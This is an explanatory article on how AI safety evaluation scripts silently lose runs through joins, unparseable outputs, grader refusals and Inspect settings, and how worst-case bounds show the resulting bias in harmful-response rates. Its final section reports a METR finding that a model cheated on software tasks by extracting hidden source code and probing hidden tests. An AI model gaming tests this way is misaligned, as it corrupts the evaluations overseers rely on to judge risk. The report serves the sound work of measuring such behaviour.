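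Counting distinct runs instead of rows would have given 480. According to a dplyr guide on CRAN, the archive of R packages, dplyr warns when keys repeat in both tables, but this case wouldn't trigger the warning because each reply occurs only once in the table of replies. Merge validation can catch the repeated verdicts. An anti-join, which returns the rows of one table that have no match in another, can list the 20 replies without a verdict.

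If the join key has too few columns, nearly every row gets duplicated. Suppose a script joins two models' replies to the verdicts on them by item number alone, without including the model. Each of 1,000 requests has two replies and two verdicts, so the 2,000 runs become 4,000 rows. Half of these rows pair one model's reply with the verdict on the other's. If the correct harmful-response rates are 8% and 6%, the script reports 7% for both models.

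### Comparing models on the items both completed

Scripts also use joins to put two models' results side by side, with one row per item. An inner join keeps only the items that both models completed. If the script in the invented evaluation had joined A's 990 remaining runs to B's 905 this way, A would have lost at least another 85 runs, although nothing was wrong with them.

Sometimes this restriction is what the researcher wants. Suppose two other models, C and D, receive 500 requests, and D crashes on the 100 hardest:

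| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful replies to the 400 other requests | 20 (5%) | 24 (6%) |
| Harmful replies to the 100 hardest requests | 30 (30%) | No results |
| Harmful-response rate over all completed runs | 10% | 6% |

On the 400 shared requests, C is slightly safer than D. D looks safer in the last row mostly because its results don't include the hardest requests. Comparing the models on shared requests removes the advantage D got from crashing, and lets the researcher examine the individual requests on which the two models behaved differently.

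The restricted comparison doesn't show how D would have handled the other 100 requests, which may be the ones that matter most for safety. It also shouldn't replace C's own score. C complied with 10% of the requests in the test, so reporting its rate as 5% because another model had crashed would be misleading. A researcher who wants the paired comparison can report it alongside the number of shared items and each model's separate rate.

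An inner join drops more items as the number of models grows. If each of ten models loses a random 5% of 500 items, joining all ten keeps only about 299 items. Adding an eleventh model that crashes often could remove many more, and the published scores of the first ten would change even though nobody had run them again.

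## What happens to outputs and verdicts that cannot be parsed?

After the join, every remaining run in the invented evaluation has a reply and a matching row in the verdicts file. That row holds the grader's full text, which explains its reasoning and should end with a line such as "Verdict: harmless". The script extracts the verdict with a regular expression, a formal description of a text pattern:

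```python
pattern = r"Verdict: (harmful|harmless)"
runs["verdict"] = runs["grader_text"].str.extract(pattern, expand=False)
runs = runs.dropna(subset=["verdict"])
# model A: 990 -> 980 runs       model B: 905 -> 850 runs
```

If the pattern doesn't occur in the text, pandas returns a missing value, and the last line deletes the row. This removes 10 of the grader's texts on A and 55 on B. In some, the grader reached its length limit before giving a verdict. In others, it wrote "Verdict: partly harmful" or declined to judge. The remaining 980 runs on A and 850 on B are the denominators of the published rates.

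The unreadable text can come from the evaluated model, as when a multiple-choice reply contains no letter, or from the grader, as here. Both failures produce the same blank cell. A missing letter may be the evaluated model's fault, but a missing verdict is a measurement failure and can occur even when the model's reply was clear.

### Why the script finds no answer

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, asked seven language models to rate answers with a single integer from 1 to 10 and to write nothing else. The script couldn't extract a valid score from 0.9% of GPT‑4.1's outputs and 2.6% of Llama‑3.1‑8B's, with the other five judges in between. The causes varied by judge:

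| What the judge wrote | Example | Share of a judge's failures |
|---|---|---:|
| A grade in words | "Score: high" | 22–42% |
| A number outside the scale | 0 or 11 | 19–28% |
| A range or an approximate number | "7–8" | 11–21% |
| Text that hit the length limit before the score | An explanation with no number | 11–47% |

These shares are probably rough. Truncation supposedly caused 47% of Qwen3‑14B's failures. At a failure rate of 1.8%, that would be about 0.85% of all its outputs, but only 0.4% reached the length limit.

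Xu and colleagues excluded the failures. They argue that this doesn't bias their comparison of original and altered answers, because failures were rare and the mix of causes was almost the same in both groups. That is fairly convincing for their comparison, but it would be less so for an average score, because the deleted rows contain information that a person could have read. A verdict of "high" or "11" clearly doesn't indicate a low score, and "7–8" gives the score to within a point.

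Parsing failures can be far more common when a model has to solve a problem before answering. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) gave 36 open models 15 tasks and told them to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. Larger models generally followed the format better, with some large exceptions. Llama‑3 70B gave answers that could not be parsed on more than 60% of the maths problems, and Qwen‑3 32B did so on about 20%. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a given passage, medium and large models often had almost no failures.

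The effect on scores was just as uneven. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the pattern-based scores with labels from another language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. Unreadable answers lowered Llama‑3 70B's maths accuracy by 29.0 percentage points, but lowered that of the much smaller Llama‑3 8B by only 0.8 points. In the maths rankings, the 70B model fell an average of 13 places out of 36.

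A low parsing failure rate doesn't guarantee a correct score, because the script still has to compare each answer with the reference. Gemma‑3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on the questions about a passage but still lost 28.7 points. Many models in the study wrote wordier answers than the reference, and the script rejected them. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a trained grader only for answers the script couldn't parse, agreement with the labels on these tasks rose from 73.0% to 75.2%. Using the grader for every answer raised it to 89.2%.

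A maths question also has no answer when the evaluated model refuses it. In a test of harmful requests, dropping refusals raises the harmful-response rate, as it did in the `try`/`except` example.

### Exclude, score as wrong or guess

When the parser finds no answer, the script can exclude the run, score it as wrong or make up an answer. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with two options each, and gives 60 readable right answers, 20 readable wrong ones and 20 that the script can't read.

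```python
answer = parse(reply)        # None if the parser finds nothing
# the script then contains one of these three lines:
if answer is None: continue                          # 60 / 80 = 75%
if answer is None: answer = "no answer"              # 60 / 100 = 60%
if answer is None: answer = random.choice(options)   # about 70 / 100 = 70%
```

Only the first line removes rows. The other two keep all 100, so counting rows wouldn't reveal that a fifth of the answers were unreadable. Random guessing at least has a rationale, which is that a model shouldn't do worse than chance merely because it ignored the format. But it adds about ten correct answers that the model never gave.

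A script can also guess without its author intending it to. This line looks like a reasonable way to read a grader's verdict:

```python
verdict = "harmful" if "harmful" in text.lower() else "harmless"
```

This line of code returns a verdict for any text. It counts the reply as harmless if the grader's text is empty, and as harmful if the grader writes "I can't assess harmful content" or even "This is not harmful". It drops no runs, but it records some verdicts that the grader never gave.

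Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, measured how much the rule for handling unreadable answers affects a model's score. They took the official scoring code of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks that test models on questions about images, then ran five open models, each small enough for a single 16 GB graphics card, and stored the outputs. They applied different rules to the same outputs, so any difference in score comes from the rule. The table shows the most that each benchmark's rule raised a model's accuracy, compared with scoring unreadable answers as wrong.

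| Benchmark | Rule for an unreadable answer | Largest gain (points) | Unreadable answers from that model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MMAD | Choose the option with the most similar spelling | 22.0 | 37% |
| OmniMedVQA | Choose the option with the most similar spelling | 8.3 | 39% |
| PMC-VQA | Choose the option with the most similar spelling | 9.7 | 61% |
| MMMU | Choose an option at random | 8.7 | 21% |
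| ScienceQA | Choose an option at random | 30.3 | 84% |
| POPE | Answer "yes" | 2.5 | 5% |
| MathVista | Extract the answer with a language model, then choose the most similar option | 1.7 | 4% |
| MathVision | Score as wrong | 0.0 | 54–69% (all five models) |

The zero for MathVision follows from its rule, because an answer scored as wrong can't add to accuracy. The zero doesn't show that the benchmark parsed the answers correctly.

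MMAD tests whether models can spot defects in industrial products. Its prompt asks for the letter of an option, but Pixtral‑12B failed to give one on 489 of 1,670 questions. MMAD's code matches such replies to the option with the most similar spelling, however slight the similarity. When asked whether a part was defective, one model replied only that the object was a nail. The code read this as "Yes", which happened to be correct.

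This rule gave Pixtral an accuracy of 65.6%, compared with 44.4% when Hasan and Lwowski scored unreadable answers as wrong. Llama‑3.2‑11B scored 74.1% with the rule and 52.2% without it. The other three models gave a letter every time, so their scores didn't change. A benchmark's designers could therefore miss the problem if they tested their code only on models like these. Truncation wasn't the main cause of the unreadable answers, since raising the length limit from 16 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) only reduced their share from 29% to 27% for Pixtral and from 37% to 33% for Llama.

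Human readers labelled 130 of the MMAD replies, including 110 that the script could not parse, to find out what the models had answered. They saw the question, the options and the reply, but not the correct answer or any rule's verdict. Two people independently labelled 40 of the replies and agreed on 38. The readers found that the models had committed to an option in only 23% of the 110 unparsed replies, and that 17% contained the correct answer in words, such as "No." The spelling rule scored 72% of these 110 replies as correct. Scoring them all as wrong gives 0%, which is also inaccurate but much closer to the readers' 17%.

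On PMC-VQA, a test with medical images, however, the spelling rule lowered Llama's score by 19.0 points overall. This benchmark applies the rule to every reply, even when its own parser has already found a letter. The rule replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 153 of 600 questions, which far outweighed the 2.0 points that Llama gained from guesses on unreadable replies.

Ignoring the model's text didn't solve the problem either. Some graders instead use the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. On OmniMedVQA, another medical test, this method chose "A" for 459 of Llama's 600 questions, although "A" was correct only 29% of the time. It put Llama's accuracy at 40.3%, compared with 56.5% under the spelling rule.

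The largest number in the table is mainly due to brackets around the answer letter. ScienceQA's parser accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B).", and 460 of Llama's 507 unreadable replies used the brackets. When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both forms and scored the remaining unreadable replies as wrong, Llama's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 74.3%. They leave ScienceQA out of their headline figure of 22 points because a slightly different prompt could have produced far fewer unreadable replies.

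Models that reason at length before answering create a different problem. Qwen3‑VL‑8B‑Thinking gave a readable answer to every MMAD question, but it often repeated the list of options in its reasoning before answering. Eleven of MMAD's thirteen scoring scripts use the last letter they find in the reply, which gives an accuracy of 78.4%. The other two use the first, which gives 68.9%. No answer is missing under either method, so the number of unreadable answers wouldn't reveal the 9.5-point difference.

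All five main models in the audit have about 12 billion parameters or fewer, and larger commercial models may follow formats more reliably. Outside MMAD and ScienceQA, the choice of rule for unreadable answers usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and didn't robustly change the ranking of models. The benchmarks also test ability rather than safety, and safety evaluations usually depend on a grader, which can fail in ways that a multiple-choice parser can't.

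### Graders that decline to judge

A model used to grade replies to harmful requests may refuse to score them. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude to score a Portuguese benchmark with six safety prompts. Claude refused to score two of them, whatever the evaluated model had replied. The script averaged the remaining scores, so the safety result covered only four prompts, and the original report didn't mention this. The team then searched its older results and found the same problem in all eight earlier files for this benchmark.

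All six evaluated models lost the same two prompts, so none gained an advantage from the refusals. But the average no longer covered the whole category, and the two missing prompts may well have been among the most sensitive. A grader that refuses only when a reply contains detailed instructions for causing harm would be a bigger problem, because it would remove runs in which the evaluated model complied, and more of them for a less safe model.

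Such refusals are easy to miss because Anthropic's API returns them as normal responses with a field that gives the reason the text stopped. No exception occurs, so code that handles errors or retries failed requests won't catch them. The value that marks a refusal also differs between providers. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how consistently language models judge when the wording of their instructions changes, lists "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for APIs compatible with OpenAI's, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. A script that checks only for "refusal" would report no refusals for the other providers.

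*JudgeSense* excludes refusals from its consistency score, because a judge that refused everything would otherwise appear perfectly consistent. It reports refusal rates separately, along with the number of comparisons left. However, each judge's score then covers only the items it did not refuse, so two judges' scores may be based on different items.

Two prompts out of six are too few to estimate how common these refusals are, and the rate probably depends on the grader and the topic. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, reports that the safety-first design of many language models can make them less suitable as judges, particularly in languages with few digital resources. If so, a grader may lose more runs in one language than in another, and a comparison of a model's safety across languages would partly reflect the grader.

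One way to handle a verdict that cannot be parsed is to send the case to a second grader. StrongREJECT, a benchmark of attacks that try to get models to answer forbidden requests, has a Python package that accepts a list of graders. If the first returns an invalid response, the package tries the next one. This can provide scores for runs that would otherwise have none. But the second grader may be stricter or more lenient than the first, and it judges only the cases that the first couldn't handle. If those cases come mostly from one model, the comparison between models will partly reflect any difference between the graders.

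UK AISI's *StrongREJECT*, the version of the benchmark for Inspect, uses a regular expression to extract three values from the grader's text: whether the evaluated model refused, how specific its reply was and how convincing it was. Separate values describe the reply in more detail than a single word would, but they create more opportunities for a parsing failure because the grader has to get the format right in three places.

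### How Inspect counts each failure

Inspect's rules depend on whose output failed. In the UK AI Security Institute's own example, an evaluation has four runs, each with a single attempt and a single scorer:

| Run | What happened | Value | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | The model answered correctly | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | The model answered incorrectly | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | The scoring code raised an error | None | No |
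| 4 | The scorer couldn't read the grader's verdict | NaN | No |

The reported accuracy is 0.5 (1/2), although only two of the four runs have a score. Inspect also records two scored runs and one unscored run, which add up to three because the run with the error appears only in its own record. If a scorer returns nothing, the run it was scoring is also missing from the unscored count.

Now suppose that in run 4 the evaluated model had to answer in a set format and didn't, so Inspect's scorer couldn't find the answer. Inspect scores such an answer as incorrect and keeps it in the denominator, so the accuracy would be 1/3. The reasoning is that following the format was part of the task. An unreadable verdict from the grader, however, provides no evidence about whether the evaluated model's answer was right, so counting the answer as wrong would penalise the model for another system's failure.

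This distinction is sensible, but real cases don't always fit it. ScienceQA's missing brackets show that a format failure can be the parser's fault, so the institute advises authors to match their extraction rules to the format they request. A grader's failure can also depend on the evaluated model's reply. A very long reply gives the grader more to discuss before its verdict, and a very harmful one may trigger a refusal. Excluding the run is fair to the model in that nobody invents a verdict, but the remaining runs may no longer be typical.

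Inspect can record a reason with each score, which helps an analyst tell these cases apart. A badly formatted answer gets the reason `invalid_response_format`, and an unreadable verdict from a built-in grader gets `grader_failed`. But the field is optional, and repeated attempts can hide the failure. Suppose a model attempts the same item twice, and the grader marks the first attempt as correct but returns no readable verdict on the second. By default, Inspect averages the available scores, gives the item a 1 and counts it as scored, so the missing verdict doesn't appear in the unscored total.

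Errors follow separate rules. By default, Inspect's `fail_on_error` setting stops the evaluation at the first error, so the example above can report 0.5 only if someone has relaxed it:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `fail_on_error=True` | Stop at the first error (the default) |
| `fail_on_error=5` | Stop if more than 5 runs have errors |
| `fail_on_error=0.1` | Stop if more than 10% of runs have errors |
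| `fail_on_error=False` | Continue however many runs have errors |

With the 10% limit, an evaluation of 1,000 runs can lose 100 of them and still finish normally. Inspect prints a warning in the terminal and shows it in its log viewer, but the warning won't appear in the output of an analysis script that reads only the scores.

The option `score_on_error` also changes the denominator, by scoring the unfinished work of a failed run. It applies when an error occurs while the evaluated model is still working on the task. If run 3 had failed in this way and its unfinished work had scored 0, the accuracy would have been 1/3. The option suits agent tasks in which a crash should count as a failure. In a test of harmful requests, an interrupted run may not contain a reply yet, and a grader could easily mark it as harmless.

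According to the UK AI Security Institute, when the two settings are used together, Inspect scores every run that had an error but gives the whole log the status "error" if the number of errors exceeds the limit. The "success" filter in the invented evaluation's script would then discard the whole log, including those scores.

Inspect also has a retry option for errors, which can rerun the whole item if the connection to the grader fails. The evaluated model then writes a new reply, which may differ from the one the grader failed to judge. The institute warns that inputs that often cause errors get more attempts and may therefore be more likely to succeed. It recommends checking whether the results of retried runs differ from the rest.

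Refusals by the evaluated model don't count as errors unless the analyst turns on `fail_on_refusal`. That setting makes sense if a provider's filter keeps interrupting a coding test. In a test of harmful requests, it would turn the refusals that the provider flags into errors, and errors don't count toward the denominator unless `score_on_error` is also on.

None of these settings treats an unreadable verdict as an error. If the invented evaluation had used one of Inspect's built-in graders, B's 55 unreadable verdicts would have appeared as unscored runs with the reason `grader_failed`. Inspect wouldn't have called the grader again, and even the strictest `fail_on_error` setting wouldn't have stopped the evaluation. The researcher would have had to check the unscored count herself.

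## How far, and in which direction, can lost runs move a safety score?

The script in the invented evaluation has lost 20 of model A's 1,000 runs and 150 of model B's, and it reports harmful-response rates of 8.0% and 6.0%. The error in each rate depends on how many runs are missing and how much they differ from the rest. The researcher can count the missing runs by subtracting the rate's denominator from the number of planned runs. It is harder to find out how the missing runs differ, because the script discarded the evidence or never read it.

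### The size of the error

Let m be the share of planned runs that the script lost, p_obs the harmful-response rate among the runs it kept, and p_lost the rate among the lost runs. The true rate over all planned runs is a weighted average of the two rates. The script reports p_obs, so the error is p_obs minus the true rate:

```
true rate = (1 − m) × p_obs + m × p_lost
error     = p_obs − true rate = m × (p_obs − p_lost)
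```

A positive error means the reported rate is too high. A script can lose half its runs and still report the right rate if the lost runs were harmful as often as the others. If it loses only 2% of the runs, the rate can't be wrong by more than two percentage points, however unusual those runs were.

For model B, m is 15% and p_obs is 6.0%:

| Share of B's lost runs that were harmful | True rate | Error in the reported 6.0% (points) |
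|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5.1% | +0.9 |
| 6% | 6.0% | 0.0 |
| 20% | 8.1% | −2.1 |
| 40% | 11.1% | −5.1 |
| 100% | 20.1% | −14.1 |

B's reported rate can be at most 0.9 points too high, but it can be up to 14.1 points too low. The possible error is lopsided in this way whenever the reported rate is low, because the lost runs can't be much less harmful than the kept ones but can be far more harmful. This doesn't mean that an understatement is more likely than an overstatement.

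### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who knows nothing about the lost runs can still calculate the lowest and highest values that the true rate could take. She counts every lost run as harmless, then counts every lost run as harmful:

```
lowest  = (1 − m) × p_obs
highest = (1 − m) × p_obs + m
```

This gives a range of 78/1,000 to 98/1,000 (7.8% to 9.8%) for A and 51/1,000 to 201/1,000 (5.1% to 20.1%) for B. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of such methods in economics, proves a more general version of the formula and shows that the bounds are sharp, meaning the data alone don't support any narrower range.

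B's range contains all of A's, so we can't tell from the data which model is safer. B is certainly safer if fewer than 27 of its 150 lost runs were harmful, and A is certainly safer if more than 47 were. Between those numbers, the answer depends on how many of A's 20 lost runs were harmful.

The distance between the bounds on a rate is m, the share of runs lost. For a score with M levels, such as a harm rating from 1 to 10, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives the distance as (M − 1)m. In the earlier example of a grader that wrote "9 (severe)", the script lost 35 of 500 ratings and reported a mean of 2.0. The bounds are 1.93 and 2.56, and the correct mean of 2.49 is close to the upper bound.

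Some quantities, such as the time an agent takes to finish a task, have no upper limit, so a single lost run could raise the mean by any amount. The median still has useful bounds. If 10% of the runs are missing, the true median lies between roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles of the runs that remain.

Running a larger evaluation doesn't narrow the bounds if the script keeps losing the same share of runs. The table compares them with the 95% sampling interval, which allows only for chance in which requests the test happened to include:

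| B's planned runs | Lost runs | Sampling interval | Worst-case bounds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 150 | 4.4–7.6% | 5.1–20.1% |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 5.5–6.5% | 5.1–20.1% |
| 100,000 | 15,000 | 5.8–6.2% | 5.1–20.1% |

Charles Manski, the economist who developed much of the theory behind these bounds, explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that a larger sample adds missing observations as well as observed ones. As the sample grows, the sampling interval shrinks around 6.0% whether or not 6.0% is right. Error bars on a published chart normally show only this interval, so they don't show that runs were lost.

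The bounds in the table also cover only the 1,000 requests in the test. Generalising to similar requests means adding sampling error at both ends, which widens B's range to about 3.7–22.6%.

### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Some statisticians have considered worst-case bounds too wide. Manski recounts that William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, and that Cochran later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the related complaint that worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero.

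That complaint applies less to evaluations. In a medical study, each patient receives only one of two treatments, so half of the outcomes needed to compare them are missing. In an evaluation, both models can answer every request. Suppose the script had lost only 20 of B's runs and found 51 harmful responses among the other 980. B's highest possible rate would then be 7.1%, below A's lowest possible rate of 7.8%, so the models could be ranked without any assumptions about the lost runs.

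Medical reviewers treat the bias from missing outcomes as small if far more patients had the event of interest than went missing, and the same check works for lost runs. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in its instructions to language models, which it tested on the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, a set of questions for judging whether a clinical trial's result is trustworthy. Model A has 78 harmful responses and 20 missing runs, which is fairly reassuring. Model B fails the check because its 150 missing runs outnumber its 51 harmful responses.

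### Missing at random and not at random

Anyone who reports 6.0% as B's rate on all 1,000 requests assumes that the lost runs were harmful as often as the others. Statisticians call this kind of assumption "missing at random". Manski defines it as the claim that the process that makes data missing is statistically independent of the actual outcomes. Social scientists often rely on it to fill in missing values, as the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little recommended.

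A weaker version of the assumption, given in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, is that lost and kept cases with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes. If the chance of losing a run still depends on its score among runs with the same recorded characteristics, the lost scores are missing not at random.

Suppose a test has 800 requests about fraud and 200 about weapons, and the script loses 100 of the weapons runs. If 32 of the 800 fraud runs are harmful (4%), as are 20 of the 100 remaining weapons runs (20%), the script reports 52/900, or 5.8%. If the weapons runs were lost because someone deleted one of two randomly divided files, the losses are random within the topic. The researcher can then apply the 20% rate to all 200 weapons requests to get the correct overall rate of about 7.2%. But if the runs were lost because the grader declined to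 judge the most detailed weapons instructions, 7.2% is also too low. If 60 of the 100 lost runs were harmful, for example, the true rate is 11.2%.

The kept runs look identical whether or not harmful replies were lost more often, so no test on the kept data can refute the assumption that runs are missing at random. A researcher can check whether losses are spread evenly across topics, models and request lengths, but she would need to see the lost replies to tell whether harmful ones disappeared more often within a topic.

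Manski argues that the assumption that outcomes are missing at random is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment, in which a random draw decides which outcomes nobody sees. But a person who analyses evaluation logs can often judge this better than the survey researchers he has in mind, because she may be able to find the line of code that lost each run. For example, a cut-off after the first 1,000 rows of a shuffled file loses runs at random, while a grader that refuses to judge dangerous text clearly loses runs because of their content.

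When the cause is less obvious, the instructions used by Huang and colleagues suggest two warning signs. Losses are more suspicious if the reasons for them differ between the two groups, or if a link with the outcome is the most likely explanation for one group losing more than the other. B lost 15% of its runs and A lost 2%, so the researcher should at least check whether B's replies contributed to the losses.

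### The true rates in the invented evaluation

Suppose the researcher recovers all 170 lost runs and obtains a verdict on each. She finds that 60 of B's 150 were harmful, as were 4 of A's 20:

| Why the script lost the runs | A: lost | A: harmful | B: lost | B: harmful | Effect on B's reported rate (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The evaluation crashed | 5 | 1 | 40 | 16 | −1.36 |
| The reply was empty or "N/A" | 5 | 0 | 30 | 2 | −0.02 |
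| The item number didn't match | 0 | 0 | 25 | 2 | −0.05 |
| The script couldn't read the verdict | 10 | 3 | 55 | 40 | −3.67 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 150 | 60 | −5.10 |

The true rates are 8.2% for A (82/1,000) and 11.1% for B (111/1,000). B is therefore 2.9 points worse than A, although the published report had it 2.0 points better. B's true rate is also well above its sampling interval of 4.4–7.6%.

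The last column applies the error formula to each cause separately. The 25 runs with mismatched item numbers were harmful about as often as the runs that were kept, so losing them caused little error. The 55 unreadable verdicts caused most of the error because 73% of the replies they covered were harmful. The grader had failed mostly on replies with a lot of dangerous detail. Recovering only the unreadable verdicts would have corrected the ranking, with rates of 8.2% for A and 10.1% for B.

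### How assumptions narrow the bounds

Researchers usually know something about why runs went missing, so they can often defend a narrower range than the worst case. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) shows how bounds shrink if the analyst caps the share of losses that depend on the outcome, or limits how much more common the outcome is among them. Similar assumptions have these effects on B's rate:

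| Assumption about B's 150 lost runs | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| The 25 with mismatched item numbers resemble the kept runs | 5.3% | 17.8% |
| They were harmful at least as often as the kept runs | 6.0% | 20.1% |
| They were harmful at most three times as often as the kept runs | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| They were harmful exactly as often as the kept runs | 6.0% | 6.0% |

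The assumption about item numbers is easy to defend but doesn't narrow the range much. The limit of three times narrows it a great deal, but it is false in this example, where the lost runs were harmful 40% of the time, nearly seven times as often as the kept ones. Someone who had not read the replies might still think the limit was cautious. It would also support the published ranking, because B's highest rate would only equal A's lowest.

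Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, because stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends showing how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. A reader who rejects the limit of three times can then use the wider bounds.

### Which way the score moves

The direction of the error depends on which runs are missing and what the test counts:

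| What the test measures | Runs missing from the score | Reported score | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Refusals | Too high | Less safe than it is |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Harmful replies that the grader wouldn't judge | Too low | Safer than it is |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Refusals | Too low | More helpful than it is |
| Success at dangerous tasks | Crashes on tasks it would have failed | Too high | More capable than it is |
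| Success at dangerous tasks | Crashes on tasks it would have solved | Too low | Less capable than it is |

The same faulty code can therefore make a model look worse on one test and better on another. The earlier `try`/`except` loop, which skipped refusals stored in a separate field, raised the reported harmful-response rate. Suppose the team reuses that loop on 1,000 harmless requests and the model refuses 150 of them. If the loop skips 100 of those refusals, the reported refusal rate is 50/900, or 5.6%, instead of 15%.

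Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose a model complies with 80 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a script drops 100 refusals and 10 of the harmful replies. The script reports 70/890, or 7.9%, which happens to be very close to the correct 8.0% even though 11% of the runs are missing. If the provider starts returning refusals in the normal field, or someone fixes only the bug that drops them, the script will report 70/990, or 7.1%, which is less accurate.

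Crashes in capability tests are harder to reason about because a crash is weak evidence of whether the model would have succeeded. Suppose an agent attempts 100 hacking tasks. It solves 30, fails 50 and crashes on 20. Leaving out the crashes gives a success rate of 37.5%, and counting them as failures gives 30%. If the crashed tasks were the hardest and the agent would have solved only 3 of them, the true rate is 33%, so the first figure is too high and the second too low. But the agent may have crashed because it got far enough to start a password search that used up the machine's memory. If it would have solved 12 of the 20, the true rate is 42% and both figures are too low.

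Whether a way of handling lost runs is conservative depends on the claim that the score has to support. Counting them as failures always gives the lower worst-case bound. This is cautious when a developer wants to advertise a model's coding ability, because the real figure can't be lower. But when the developer wants to show that the model can't carry out a cyberattack, it is the most favourable choice available. Counting blank verdicts as harmless is favourable in the same way, because it gives the lowest possible harmful-response rate.

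Worst-case bounds account only for runs counted as missing. If a fallback rule guesses an answer for a run, that run isn't counted as missing, so wrong guesses can put the true score outside the bounds.

### Malformed outputs in a medical benchmark

In Huang and colleagues' results, the same missing runs can affect one ranking but not another. For each of 626 assessments, a model had to answer 22 questions about a clinical trial and rate five kinds of bias. Huang and colleagues then used fixed rules to check whether the ratings followed from the answers. The answers had to be in JSON, a structured text format, and use permitted codes. The software retried malformed outputs, and the scores cover only those it could eventually parse.

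GPT 5.1 had all 626 outputs parsed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest score, had only 554. The bounds in this table follow from the published scores and counts:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parsed assessments | 554 | 625 |
| Consistent at every level, as reported | 45.1% | 38.4% |
| Worst-case bounds over 626 assessments | 39.9–51.4% | 38.3–38.5% |

If all 72 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's missing assessments had been inconsistent, its lead would shrink from 6.7 points to about 1.5, so the missing data could not have changed the ranking on this measure.

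The paper also reports how often models correctly answered or skipped a question that depended on an earlier answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 98.88% against 98.85% for the next model. Because 11.5% of its assessments are missing, its score over all 626 could be anywhere from about 87.5% to 99.0%, so its 0.03-point lead means very little.

Huang and colleagues exclude malformed outputs so that formatting errors don't count as errors of logic. This helps them interpret the lowest scores. For example, all 626 of Llama 3.3 70B's outputs were parsed, and the model was never consistent at every level, so formatting can't explain its score of zero. The exclusion is less suitable for someone choosing a model for a hospital's software, where a malformed output may also be a failure.

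### Unreadable verdicts in a study of judges

Lost answers can also weaken a finding without overturning it. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether language models change their verdicts when they judge many items in one conversation. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals. They saw each item alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. In two of the three versions of this history, most of the earlier answers were the same.

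The history shifted the answers by about five percentage points on average. Temkit reports this as an effect size of −0.17, the average shift divided by the standard deviation. By the paper's formula, a negative value means answers moved away from the history's majority answer, but the paper's summary describes a shift towards it.

The script couldn't extract a yes or no from 5,965 of 84,088 responses (7.09%) and left them out. The share left out was 9.7% for items shown alone and between 6.3% and 7.4% for items with a history. It was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because they gave answers such as "This depends on ...", while DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 4 of 8,190 responses left out. A model that answers "it depends" is probably unsure, and Temkit found that the history affected unsure models the most. The missing responses may therefore have differed from the rest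 in how much the history affected them, which is what the study was measuring.

Temkit filled in the missing answers twice, once to make the effect as small as possible and once to make it as large as possible, and got about −0.03 and −0.32. The effect was negative both times, which is fairly good evidence that the missing answers didn't create it. Its size is much less certain, and at −0.03 it would be too small to matter for most purposes. Temkit considers both extremes implausible, since every missing answer would have to push the result in the same direction. The figure of −0.17 is near the middle of this range, although one passage calls it the optimistic end.

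These bounds don't cover every way the study lost or misread data. Daily limits on API use left Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,470 responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 990, while most models had 8,190. If all twelve models were meant to have 8,190, the readable answers make up 79% of the planned runs. The limits probably had nothing to do with what the models answered, so these losses may not bias either Gemini model's own score. But they do give the two models less weight in the average.

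Temkit had also replaced an earlier parser that recognised "no" more readily than "yes". On the same 75,898 responses, the new parser changed the effect from −0.14 to −0.17, although the unparseable share fell only from 8.32% to 7.85%. Most of the change in the effect came from 1,643 answers that the old parser had read as "no" and the new one read as "yes". None of these had been missing, so worst-case bounds on the old results would have treated them all as correctly parsed.

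### Cheating runs in a time-horizon estimate

The largest difference comes from a case where the evaluator made the choice openly. The research organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR uses the test to help judge whether a model could automate AI research, so an error in either direction affects its view of the risk.

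GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put code in its intermediate submissions that was designed to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours).

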